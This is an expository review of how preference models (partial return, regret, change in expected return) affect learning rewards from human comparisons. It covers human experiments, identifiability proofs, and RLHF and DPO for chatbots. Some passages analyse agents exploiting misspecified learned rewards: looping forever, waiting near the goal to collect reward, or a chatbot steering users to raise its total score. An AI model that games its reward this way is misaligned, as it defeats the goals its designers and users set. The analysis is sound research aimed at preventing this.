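| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
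| Reworded question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

In the first experiment, people compared clips of the van game. One group also saw each clip's partial return. Another saw each clip's regret, along with the two quantities needed to calculate it. The control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody was told to use the numbers.

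Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 39 people in the partial return group, 43 in the regret group and 42 in the control group. An appendix mentions a second round of data with 25, 22 and 8 people. Since nobody judged more than 50 pairs, these seem to be additional participants.

When people were shown each clip's partial return, it correctly predicted 27 percentage points more of their answers than of the control group's. When they were shown regret, the difference was 20 points. But someone who isn't sure which clip is better may just pick the one with the better number. The result therefore shows that people will use a number if they have one, not that they came to care about it. The method is also impractical, because displaying these numbers requires already having the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

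### Training people to use a rule

In the second experiment, people no longer saw the numbers on the screen and were taught to work them out. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips.

The partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far". They practised on three clips, judged six pairs without guidance, and then learned that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far. They judged twelve more pairs with feedback. Halfway through those, they read a warning not to choose a path because the van "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future".

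The regret group followed the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V*(end). They didn't have to learn V*(start), since both clips in a pair began in the same cell. They were warned not to choose a path just because it had the higher score so far.

Both trained groups moved towards the model they had learned, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had also changed the question. The partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", the regret group answered "which path has the highest biggest possible final score", and the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The trained groups were therefore reporting the result of a calculation rather than a preference, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

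The groups also differed in how many people failed the test of the rules. The researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Perhaps learning to look ahead helped the regret group answer the questions about roadblocks and brick.

Afterwards, the trained groups rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. This is some of the clearest evidence that people find it natural to look beyond the end of a clip. It isn't evidence that they prefer good decisions to lucky ones, because the rule they learned was about the score the van could still reach, and the game involved no luck.

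The training would be more useful if people could learn a rule in a simple game and then apply it to a task whose rewards nobody has written down. The spaceship game tested whether they could, and only the training in partial return carried over.

The regret group rated their ability to work out the quantity they had learned at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the partial return group. But they agreed with their rule more, at 6.6 compared with 4.8. The researchers suggest that training people's intuition for good decisions may work better than making them calculate.

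There was also less room for improvement, since regret already predicted 73% of the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that regret fitted this untrained group better than partial return fitted the people trained in it, but this doesn't hold for the share of answers predicted correctly, which was 73% for regret and 86% for partial return. A better comparison is within the untrained group, where regret predicted 73% of the answers and partial return 60%. Regret also did better in the other three control groups that played games without chance.

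### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is the cheapest of the three interventions, because it needs no training and no knowledge of the rewards. To choose the wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed questions themselves and voted on them. Each of three groups then judged the same pairs with a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
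- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

Each group had nine people instead of the planned ten, because the researchers couldn't find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the test on the rules. They removed the data of 33 of the 60 participants.

When people were asked about immediate outcomes, partial return predicted 65% of their answers, up from 55%. The question about decision-making had no clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report in their summary that it slightly improved the regret model's accuracy, but their figures show a slight fall, from 69.9% to 68.7%. This suggests that people asked which path they prefer already answer much as they would if asked about decision-making, at least when chance plays no part.

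As in the 2022 study, the significance tests treat every answer as a separate data point. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual participants could shift the result. This matters little for the largest effects, but the 10-point effect of the question about immediate outcomes should be tested with more people.

### A game in which luck matters

Only the last experiment can separate regret from change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the van game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, and the trip costs nothing. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from the destination, because it will probably come out closer, but a bad decision when the van is already near.

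A variant of the straight road shows how the two models can make different predictions. Suppose there is a tunnel 10 moves from the goal. It works only once, and the van is equally likely to come out 2 or 12 moves from the goal. Entering takes one move, so the tunnel route takes 1 + 7 = 8 moves on average. V* at the entrance is therefore −8.

| What the van does | Regret | Change in expected return |
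|---|---|---|
| Enters and comes out 2 moves from the goal | 0 | +5 |
| Enters and comes out 12 moves from the goal | 0 | −5 |
| Drives on towards the goal | 2 | −2 |

The regret model predicts that 88% of labellers will prefer the unlucky van to the one that drives on, because entering was the right decision. The change-in-expected-return model predicts that 95% will prefer the van that drives on, because it ends up in a better position.

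Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the same kind of disagreement with a picture of two paths, but the caption contains a mistake. It states that change in expected return favours the left path, which has the better outcome, and also the right path, which shows the better decision. Under the definitions in the text, change in expected return favours the left path and only regret favours the right one. The caption of the neighbouring picture, which shows a game without chance, describes the right path in the same words. They are correct there because the two models agree when chance plays no part, so the phrase was probably copied from that caption.

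Three groups of ten people judged clips of the tunnel game. The control group and the regret group got the same questions as in the previous experiment. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this question would draw attention to where the van ended up as well as what it had earned.

Neither question had a significant effect on how well the answers fitted the intended model. The question about decision-making lowered the share of answers that regret predicted from 66% to 61%, though the fall could be due to chance. The question meant to favour change in expected return made the answers fit regret significantly better, but the researchers report the p-value as below 0.05 in one place and below 0.01 in another. This result is weak evidence because it was unplanned and came from two groups of ten.

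The control group's answers are more informative because they come closest to showing whether people naturally judge decisions or outcomes. Change in expected return predicted 67.8% of them, and regret predicted 65.9%. There were at most 500 answers, so the gap is at most about ten answers, too few to favour either model. The two models must also have made the same prediction for many pairs, for example when neither van entered a tunnel.

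The outcome bias studies suggest that outcomes would have some influence here, but the difference is too small to confirm this. People may also have found it hard to identify the best decision. To judge whether a van should enter a tunnel, they would have to average over all the places where it might come out, whereas they could see on the screen where it did come out.

### Whether the question creates the preference

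Different questions led similar people to give different answers about the same clips, which makes it harder to say that any one model describes how people choose. Partial return fits people's answers better when they are asked about immediate outcomes than when they are asked what they prefer. A claim about human preferences therefore has to specify what people were asked and how they were trained beforehand.

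Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions don't change what people want. In their account, a person's reward function stays the same, and the interventions affect only how the person uses it to choose between clips. Someone who wants deliveries and dislikes collisions can still give different answers when asked which van has earned more and which drove better.

The researchers also address the objection that their interventions only taught people more about the rewards. Everyone whose data they kept had passed a test of the rules. If one group had simply understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both models better than the other groups' answers did. But in the experiments that used on-screen numbers, training in the same game or reworded questions, each model best fitted the group that the researchers had steered towards it.

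This is a good answer to that objection, but it doesn't show that the reward function would stay the same outside the experiment. The researchers had told participants what everything was worth, so the wording of a question could do little to change those values. A labeller who compares two ways for a robot to help an elderly person hasn't been told what anything is worth. Asking about "immediate outcomes" might make this labeller care more about speed and less about comfort, and we couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the labeller's values had changed or only the method of judging.

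Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that labellers' answers may not simply report a fixed preference. In some studies, people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such answers are better understood as survey responses, which are affected by how the question is worded.

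The researchers' plots of the answers to all three questions in the van game suggest that the change in state value still influenced people's choices, even among those asked about immediate outcomes. Teaching people a rule or showing them a number moved them towards partial return more easily than rewording a question did. Their tendency to look ahead seems fairly robust, but the evidence on whether they discount luck is much weaker.

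If people can answer both kinds of question, an algorithm could learn from both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting a separate set of answers for each model. In their lottery example, the algorithm could then learn from the answers based on partial return that winning is better than losing, and from those based on regret that it is better not to buy a ticket.

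## What each kind of preference reveals about the goal

If training and wording can change how people choose, it matters which way of choosing would help an algorithm most. A model could describe people perfectly and still be a poor basis for learning, because labellers with opposite goals might give the same answers. Knox and colleagues separate the question of which model describes people from what they call the normative question: if we could decide how people choose, which model would make their answers most informative?

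### What counts as recovering a goal

Suppose a labeller follows some preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. An algorithm that knows the model looks for the reward function that best fits the answers. Knox and colleagues call the preference model identifiable if every best-fitting reward function has the same optimal behaviour as the labeller's own. This must hold for every task, every true reward function and every segment length.

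The definition doesn't require the exact rewards. A reward function with every number doubled would also do, because the best routes stay the same.

### Why regret passes the test

The proof for the regret model has five steps:

1. With unlimited answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted choice frequencies match the real ones, so any best-fitting reward function reproduces them exactly.
2. The labeller picks the segment with less regret more than half the time, and splits evenly when the regrets are equal. The frequencies therefore give a complete ranking of segments by regret.
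3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has at least one optimal action, so such segments exist, and they tie for first place.
4. Any optimal action can start a segment that continues optimally, so it appears in at least one of the top segments. Actions that are not optimal never appear there.
5. The top segments therefore give a list of the optimal actions in every state, which is all that is needed to describe optimal behaviour. The best-fitting reward function produces the same ranking, so it also produces the same list.

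On the straight road, every one-move segment has a regret of 0 if it goes towards the goal and 2 if it goes away from it, so the top of the ranking contains exactly the moves the agent should make.

The proof works for any labeller who favours the segment with less regret and whose idea of optimal behaviour is correct. The labeller's choices don't have to follow the logistic rule, so the proof also covers a labeller who never makes a mistake.

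It also requires faultless segments to tie regardless of where they start, but the weights fitted to the van data favour those near the destination. Using pairs of segments that start in the same state avoids this problem, because the best segments from each state still show which actions are optimal there.

### A gamble that labellers can't price

Partial return fails the test in three situations. In one, labellers make no mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. The agent should take the risk if a win is worth 11, because the gamble then averages 0.5, but play safe if a win is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5.

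| | A win pays 11 | A win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Gamble | Play safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tie |

A labeller who judges by regret gives opposite answers in the two cases, but one who adds up rewards gives the same answers in both, so we can't tell from the second labeller's answers whether the gamble is worth taking, however many we collect.

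Change in expected return fails in the same way as partial return, because it also ranks the winning clip above the safe one and the losing clip below it. The more people give credit for luck, therefore, the less an algorithm can learn from their answers about which risks they would accept.

Partial return can also fail in tasks without chance events. Suppose an agent can leave a room by a direct exit that costs 3 or by a detour of two moves. The detour is better if each of its moves costs 1, but the direct exit is better if each costs 2. In both cases, a one-move clip of the detour has a higher partial return than a clip of the direct exit, so preferences between these clips can't reveal which route is better. Two-move clips would reveal it here, but Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed clip length there is a task with a longer detour that causes the same problem.

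### How much the labeller's mistakes can reveal

Real labellers are inconsistent, and under the logistic rule, how often they prefer one clip to another depends on how far apart the two scores are. Suppose a labeller is noisy enough that 10 points of reward count as one point of score. This labeller prefers the safe clip to the losing one 73% of the time. They prefer the winning clip to the safe one 75% of the time if the reward for winning is 11, but only 71% if it is 9. With enough answers, an algorithm could distinguish these two cases.

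In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a much stronger version of this. If labellers judge by partial return with logistic noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Without noise, the comparisons give only the order of the segments. They also show that comparisons between gambles would supply the missing information. For example, a labeller could say whether they prefer the safe clip or an even chance of the other two.

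The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the logistic form, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an undesirable crutch. Relying on noise also works badly when the labeller is too consistent. If each point of reward counted as a full point of score, the labeller would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win pays 11, and about once in 8,100 if it pays 9. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish these two rates.

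In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), almost everyone prefers a chatbot answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are nearly the same, although the difference in medical advice matters far more. The paper also argues that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

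This last objection is weaker when many pairs share the same few rewards. The van data contain only about 1.5 answers per pair, but the algorithm had just six numbers to learn, so answers about different pairs could substitute for repeated answers about the same pair.

Noise can also have causes unrelated to reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = attention × (reward of 1 − reward of 2) + default

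where the default is a lean towards one option that has nothing to do with its reward. A 75% preference has log-odds of about 1.1. It could come from a reward difference of 1.1 with full attention, a difference of 11 with a tenth of the attention, or no difference at all and a default of 1.1. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any set of rewards fit the choice frequencies, so more answers of the same kind don't help. Defaults would undermine regret as well, because they can change which segment a labeller chooses more often. Regret is less exposed to the problem of attention, since its proof uses only the order of the segments.

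### A constant that choices can't detect

The third problem, a constant added to every reward, remains under partial return even when preferences are noisy. The predicted probabilities for clips of equal length stay the same, even if the constant turns "reach the goal" into "avoid the goal". Under regret, such a constant changes the probabilities, because reaching the goal then counts as a mistake.

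An unknown constant is harmless when it is added once to every episode's score, because it doesn't change which episode is best. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) learns scores for whole episodes, which comparisons determine only up to such a constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the same ambiguity for single items such as chatbot replies, and adds that comparisons must link the items to each other. If people compare poems only with poems, their answers don't show how a poem ranks against anything else. A constant added at every step can change which episode is best, because longer episodes then gain more.

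The problem does not arise in tasks of fixed length. In other tasks, clips in which the episode ends early can reveal the constant, provided the algorithm fixes the reward after the end of an episode at 0. Suppose clip A shows a move over plain road, a delivery and then one empty step after the episode has ended, while clip B shows a delivery followed by two empty steps. Their partial returns are 49 and 50, so the labeller will tend to prefer B. If the algorithm adds 2 to every reward except those of the empty steps, the totals become 53 and 52. The model then predicts that the labeller will tend to prefer A, so the labeller's actual preferences are evidence against the shift.

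Two proofs about partial return seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy choices reveal the entire reward function, while Knox and colleagues conclude that they don't even reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. The first proof sets rewards to 0 after an episode ends and lets labellers compare clips of different lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. The second requires clips of equal length.

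### One-step segments and the discount factor

When segments are one step long, preferences based on partial return also don't reveal how much the labeller discounts later rewards, because the discount factor γ only affects rewards from the second step onward.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now, or get nothing now and 12 on the next step. It should wait if γ = 1, but take the 10 if γ = 0.5, because the 12 is then worth only 6. A one-step clip shows either 10 or 0, so a labeller who judges by partial return prefers the 10 whatever the value of γ. A labeller who judges by regret prefers waiting when γ = 1, because taking the 10 has a regret of 2, and prefers taking the 10 when γ = 0.5, because waiting has a regret of 4.

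This failure is easy to fix if someone can supply γ to the algorithm, and Skalse and colleagues assume that γ is known. Longer segments would also help. Regret's advantage here is mostly theoretical so far, because Knox and colleagues generally set γ by hand in their experiments and did not try to learn it from the answers.

### What regret leaves open

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites the 2022 study for the view that regret has better identifiability than partial return. This is true if the aim is to find optimal behaviour in the task that labellers saw, but less clear if the learned rewards are to be used elsewhere.

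Choices based on regret depend on the rewards only through the optimal advantage A*, so any change to the rewards that leaves A* alone is invisible. Skalse and colleagues worked out what such changes look like for a demonstrator who picks actions by applying the logistic rule to A*, and the same ambiguity applies to these labellers. One kind of change is potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

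Φ can be any function of the state that is 0 after the episode ends. On the straight road, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and γ be 1. A move towards the goal now earns 0 instead of −1, and a move away earns −2. The regrets are still 0 and 2, so, as in the bootstrapped model with an added start term, we can't tell from the choices whether the person likes making progress or wants to arrive.

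The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a chance event while keeping the average the same. In the gamble that pays 11 or −10, an algorithm could swap the two payments. The average would still be 0.5, so every regret would stay the same. But if the chance of winning rose to 90%, the gamble's true value would be 8.9, while its value under the learned rewards would be −7.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions change, rewards with this ambiguity can give almost any answer. The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on the result.

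So preferences based on regret can reveal the best behaviour in one environment under weaker assumptions about noise than preferences based on partial return. Partial return can in principle reveal the rewards themselves, which also work in other environments, but only with the right kind of noise and segments of different lengths.

### Learning from simulated labellers

The proofs assume unlimited answers. To see what happens with fewer, Knox and colleagues generated 100 variants of the van game with different sizes, layouts and rewards. For each map, they drew random three-move segments and had a program label the pairs by partial return or by regret. They then learned a reward function from each set of labels using the matching model, and found the best route under each one.

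Knox and colleagues scored the result on a scale where 0 is a van that moves at random and 1 is optimal driving, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The table shows the number of maps on which each model was near-optimal. They don't specify whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless labels.

| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
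| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

Regret had a higher average score than partial return at every dataset size, with and without noise. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 12 of the 14 tests, and the two exceptions were the datasets with only three comparisons. Partial return still did better on some maps; with 100 comparisons, for example, it was near-optimal on eight maps where regret was not.

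Longer clips helped the partial return model a lot when labels were noiseless, as the detour example suggests, but had no significant effect on the regret model. With 20-move clips and noiseless labels, the two models performed about equally well.

Knox and colleagues also tested the models on small maps with gambles. A safe cell gave a reward of 50, and risky cells gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Each condition used ten maps and 3,000 comparisons per map. The regret model was near-optimal on every map.

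| Payments in a risky cell | Average | Partial return, noiseless labels | Partial return, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 maps failed | 10 of 10 |

The first two rows are easy for partial return. In the first, even winning the gamble gives less reward than the safe cell, and in the second, the gamble and the safe cell are worth almost the same. The last two rows require the algorithm to weigh a large gain against a large loss, and noise enabled partial return to succeed in only one of them.

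These experiments measure how informative the labels are when labellers follow the model that the algorithm assumes. When Knox and colleagues trained each model on labels generated by the other, both did worse. Performance dropped more for the regret model than for the partial return model, so wrongly assuming regret seems riskier than wrongly assuming partial return.

### Learning from people

With human answers, the main advantage of regret was that it needed fewer of them. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 answers about the van game into equal parts and learned a reward function from each part. With 18 to 91 answers per part, regret produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always did so, although regret usually scored slightly higher.

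The result for partial return depends on the second batch of pairs. With the first batch alone, partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues then restored the second batch but left out the clips that end early, and got the same two scores. Those clips protect partial return against the constant shift. The −12.7 is consistent with a van that keeps driving and losing reward on the road instead of delivering.

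The researchers also tested the rewards learned from human preferences on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The regret model did better for some amounts of data, but none of the differences was significant. The algorithm could learn only one number for each kind of event and could not reward particular locations, so this test was easier for both models than one with a more flexible reward function would be.

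Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues help check whether partial return does badly only because people don't follow it. When they trained people to judge by regret, the regret learner was near-optimal more often than with the control group's answers. But the partial return learner performed comparatively poorly on answers from people trained in partial return, even though the training had brought their choices closer to that model. Showing people the numbers on screen improved learning under both models. So getting people to conform to partial return can help, but it doesn't always make their answers good enough to learn from.

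### The price of computing regret

The shortcut that Knox and colleagues use to avoid planning again at every revision of the rewards relies on successor features, which are running totals of what a given way of driving will lead to. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each move by a list of features, such as whether the van crossed brick or hit a sheep. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight. The van game has six weights to learn.
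2. Build a library of driving strategies. Knox and colleagues drew random weights, worked out the best strategy for each set, and stopped after 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. This gave 70 reward functions for the map used with people. They removed strategies that were optimal under the true rewards, since a real application would be unlikely to have them.
3. For each strategy, calculate how much of each feature the van can expect to accumulate from every cell and after every possible move. These totals are the successor features, and they don't depend on the weights.
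4. For any guess at the weights, multiply the totals by the weights to get the value of each strategy. The best of these values is the estimate of V* or Q*.
5. Use the estimates to calculate the regret of each segment, compare the predicted choices with the labeller's answers, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and return to step 4.

Suppose that, from the same cell, one stored strategy crosses five plain cells and delivers, and another crosses three brick cells and delivers. If the reward is −1 for each plain cell, −2 for each brick cell and +50 for a delivery, the strategies are worth 45 and 44, so the estimate of V* there is 45. If the algorithm changes its estimate of the brick reward to −1, the second strategy becomes the best, and the estimate of V* rises to 47 without any new planning.

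In practice, it replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the best strategy. The estimate then changes smoothly with the weights, so they can be adjusted by following the gradient.

The strategies in the library limit how accurate the estimates can be. If they all drive badly from some cell, the algorithm will underestimate V* there, and a good move can even appear to have negative regret. The identifiability proof assumes exact regret, so it doesn't cover this approximation.

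Even with this shortcut, learning was slower than with partial return, and the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked. Knox and colleagues found no sign of overfitting with six weights, but warn that a more complex reward function might need a separate set of answers for testing.

The problem is harder when nobody can list the relevant features or build a useful library of strategies, as in a task where the agent sees only camera images. Knox and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and adding new strategies to the library as the reward estimate improves, but they did not test either idea. They are encouraged by progress in inverse reinforcement learning, where early algorithms also had to solve a planning problem for every guess at the rewards but later methods need less computation. Other researchers avoid calculating optimal values.

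## Why learning from summed reward often works even if people judge by regret

Most systems that learn from comparisons add up the rewards in each segment, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and never calculate an optimal value. This approach has since helped to produce widely used chatbots. If people judge by regret, these systems rely on a wrong model of how people answer, which makes their success hard to explain.

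Some of the successes are expected, because the labels came from a program that added up rewards. Knox and colleagues explain the successes with human labels in their 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward. They argue that the algorithm learns the optimal advantage, A*, instead of the reward function its designers have in mind, and that an agent that treats A* as a reward usually behaves well.

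### The same calculation with two meanings

A partial return learner gives each step a number, g, and adds the numbers up over a clip:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(sum of g over 1 − sum of g over 2)

This formula doesn't require g to be a reward. If labellers add up rewards, the g that best fits their choices is the reward. If they judge by regret, their score for a clip is the sum of A* over its moves, so the best-fitting g is A*. The code and the loss are the same in both cases.

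This works only if g can depend on the agent's position, because A* does. A neural network can represent such a g, but the six numbers in the van game can't, which may be one reason partial return did worse there on simulated regret labels.

### Why the best route stays the same

In a deterministic task with γ = 1, the advantage of a move is its reward plus the change in state value:

A*(s, a) = r + V*(next state) − V*(s)

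As with regret, all the state values except the first cancel over a complete episode, so the sum of A* is the return minus V*(start). Every route from the same starting state has the same V*(start), so subtracting it doesn't change which route is best.

On the straight road, an agent that starts 2 moves from the goal has a V* of −2. The table compares three routes.

| Distances from the goal | True rewards | Return | A* of each move | Sum of A* |
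|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −2, 0, 0, 0 | −2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −6 | −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −4 |

The sums in the last column are all 2 higher than the returns, so the order is the same.

Knox and colleagues also prove the result for tasks with random outcomes. No action has an A* above 0, so an agent that collects A* as its reward can never total more than 0. Every state has at least one action with an A* of exactly 0, so the agent can always achieve that total. The best attainable future reward is therefore 0 from every state, and the agent only has to compare the A* values of its available actions. The discount factor no longer matters, because it would only multiply zeros.

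Using A* as the reward is a case of potential shaping, with V* as the potential. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell singled out this potential because it makes a task especially easy to learn. With the true rewards, a step in either direction gives −1, so the agent has to learn from experience which direction leads to the goal. A* gives −2 as soon as the agent steps the wrong way.

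Knox and colleagues measured this effect with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, on 100 small grids. The agents learned fastest with the exact A*, more slowly with an estimate of A* from 100,000 simulated comparisons, and slowest with the true reward.

But an agent that already has A* can act greedily, choosing the action with the highest A* in each state, without any trial and error. Running reinforcement learning on A* uses computation and experience to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that A* already provides. People who treat A* as a reward may also reuse it after the goal has moved, when it no longer applies.

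### When the learned numbers are slightly off

The proof assumes that the algorithm learns A* exactly. In practice it learns an approximation, which may be off by the same constant at every step because comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect such a shift.

On the straight road, A* is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. Suppose the algorithm learns 1.5 and −0.5 instead, which predict the same choices. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards gains 1 each time it moves away and back, so it never finishes. A greedy agent still reaches the goal, because 1.5 is higher than −0.5.

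Knox and colleagues call a stretch of behaviour that returns to its starting state a loop. An agent that maximises summed reward will never end the episode if some loop has a positive total, but will end it if every loop has a negative total, even in a task it should continue forever.

The test used 90 grids of three to ten cells. On 60 of them the best policy was to finish, and on the other 30 it was to keep going. The 1,080 runs varied in the number of comparisons, the clip length and the noise in the labels. In 1,005 runs, treating the learned numbers as rewards worked exactly as well as acting greedily on them. In 73 of the other 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which approach would do better. Both approaches were near-optimal in the last two.

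The two approaches always performed equally well once the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action in every state scored 0. They advise against this shift because it would do harm if labellers did add up rewards, by making a delivery worth no more than the best move in any other cell.

They prefer to include clips that continue past the end of an episode with empty steps worth 0, as in the second batch of van data. On 30 larger grids, such clips brought the best value in each state closer to 0. They also improved the agents that treated the numbers as rewards, while greedy agents did about as well without them. In two figure captions, the greedy agents are the ones that improved, but the main text and an appendix contradict this, so both captions probably have the labels swapped.

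In these results, wrongly assuming that people judge by partial return did little damage on average. But Knox and colleagues warn that even with the extra clips, this assumption often gives the agent an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. A household robot with the wrong bias might never stop cleaning, or might stop as soon as it could.

The simulated labellers in these experiments also followed the regret model exactly, whereas people in the van study gave the starting position only about half the weight that regret gives it. The people's scores are roughly the sum of A* plus 0.4 times V*(start). A learned reward is added at every step, so it can't count the starting value just once. The learner might approximate that value with a small reward for being in any promising position, and an agent could then collect the reward repeatedly by waiting near the goal, a case the proof doesn't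 cover.

### Chatbots and the single reply

Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. The prompt is the state, and each reply is a one-step segment. Both segments start in the same state, so if the conversation also ends after the reply, the partial return and regret models predict the same preferences.

If the conversation continues, the two models can give different results. Suppose a user asks a vague question. The chatbot can guess what the user means, which is worth 3 now and nothing later, or ask for clarification, which is worth 0 now but allows an answer worth 5 on the next turn.

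| Reply | Reward now | Q* | A* | Share of choices under partial return | Share of choices under regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 3 | 3 | −2 | 95% | 12% |
| Ask for clarification | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 88% |

Knox and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT and Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, fitted a score to people's choices and called it a reward. Rewards in a conversation should add up over its turns, but the developers trained each model to maximise only the score of its next reply. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, and they gave no reason for it. If the score really is a reward, this training would teach the chatbot to guess, because it ignores the rewards from later turns.

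Under the regret model, the same procedure produces the same chatbot but needs no such assumption. The score is then A*, which already includes a reply's effect on later turns, so the highest-scoring reply is the best one for any discount factor.

This makes the procedure more coherent, but it isn't evidence that the labellers thought ahead. They may have judged each reply by itself, in which case the chatbot learned to do well only on the current turn.

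A chatbot also writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some training methods treat every token as a separate action. Knox and colleagues regard this as a way of searching for a good reply. These actions don't add turns to the conversation, because the user responds only to the finished text.

### Conversations and longer tasks

The choice of model matters again when developers want a system to learn from the long-term results of its actions, as they might for an assistant in a long conversation or an agent using software tools to complete a task. They would then have to add up scores over many turns.

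If the scores come from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own unknown constant added to its scores. In the example above, scores of −2 and 0 fit people's choices as well as scores of 8 and 10. The constant doesn't affect which reply the chatbot chooses if it maximises the score of one reply at a time. But if it maximises the total score over a conversation, it can raise that total by steering the user towards prompts with high constants or by keeping the conversation going. This is the same as the loop problem, except that each prompt has its own constant instead of one constant applying to the whole task.

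Comparisons between parts of longer conversations would supply some of the missing information. But the parts could start from different situations and stop before the task is finished, so the start and end values would no longer cancel. Developers would have to decide whether people had judged each part by its rewards or by its decisions. Knox and colleagues recommend the regret model for learning a reward function in this setting, but admit that calculating regret in such complex tasks is still a research problem.

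### Learning the policy without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this calculation in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. Their method, CPL, learns a policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward function.

The derivation relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy, π*, then chooses each action with a probability that depends on its advantage:

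π*(a|s) = e^(A*(s, a)/α), and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

Hejna and colleagues put the second expression into the regret model. The score of a clip becomes

score = α × [log π(a₀|s₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + …]

with later terms discounted if γ is below 1. The algorithm adjusts π until these scores fit the labellers' choices, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose α is 1 and the current policy on the straight road moves towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A clip of two moves towards the goal scores 2 × log 0.9 = −0.21, and a clip of two moves away scores 2 × log 0.1 = −4.61. The policy therefore predicts that 99% of labellers will prefer the first clip. If fewer do, the algorithm brings the two probabilities closer together.

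One could also fit A* directly, as a partial return learner in effect does. But the learned numbers form a valid advantage function in this setting only if e^(A*/α) adds up to 1 over the actions in every state, which is hard to enforce when a robot can choose from a continuous range of movements. Learning a policy avoids this problem because its probabilities add up to 1 by definition. This also removes the unknown constant, since the algorithm can't raise the probability of every action at once.

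Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from labellers who follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

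If every clip is one step long and both clips start in the same state, CPL reduces to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots from comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from rewards, but the same formula follows from regret because the reward and regret models predict the same preferences between single replies.

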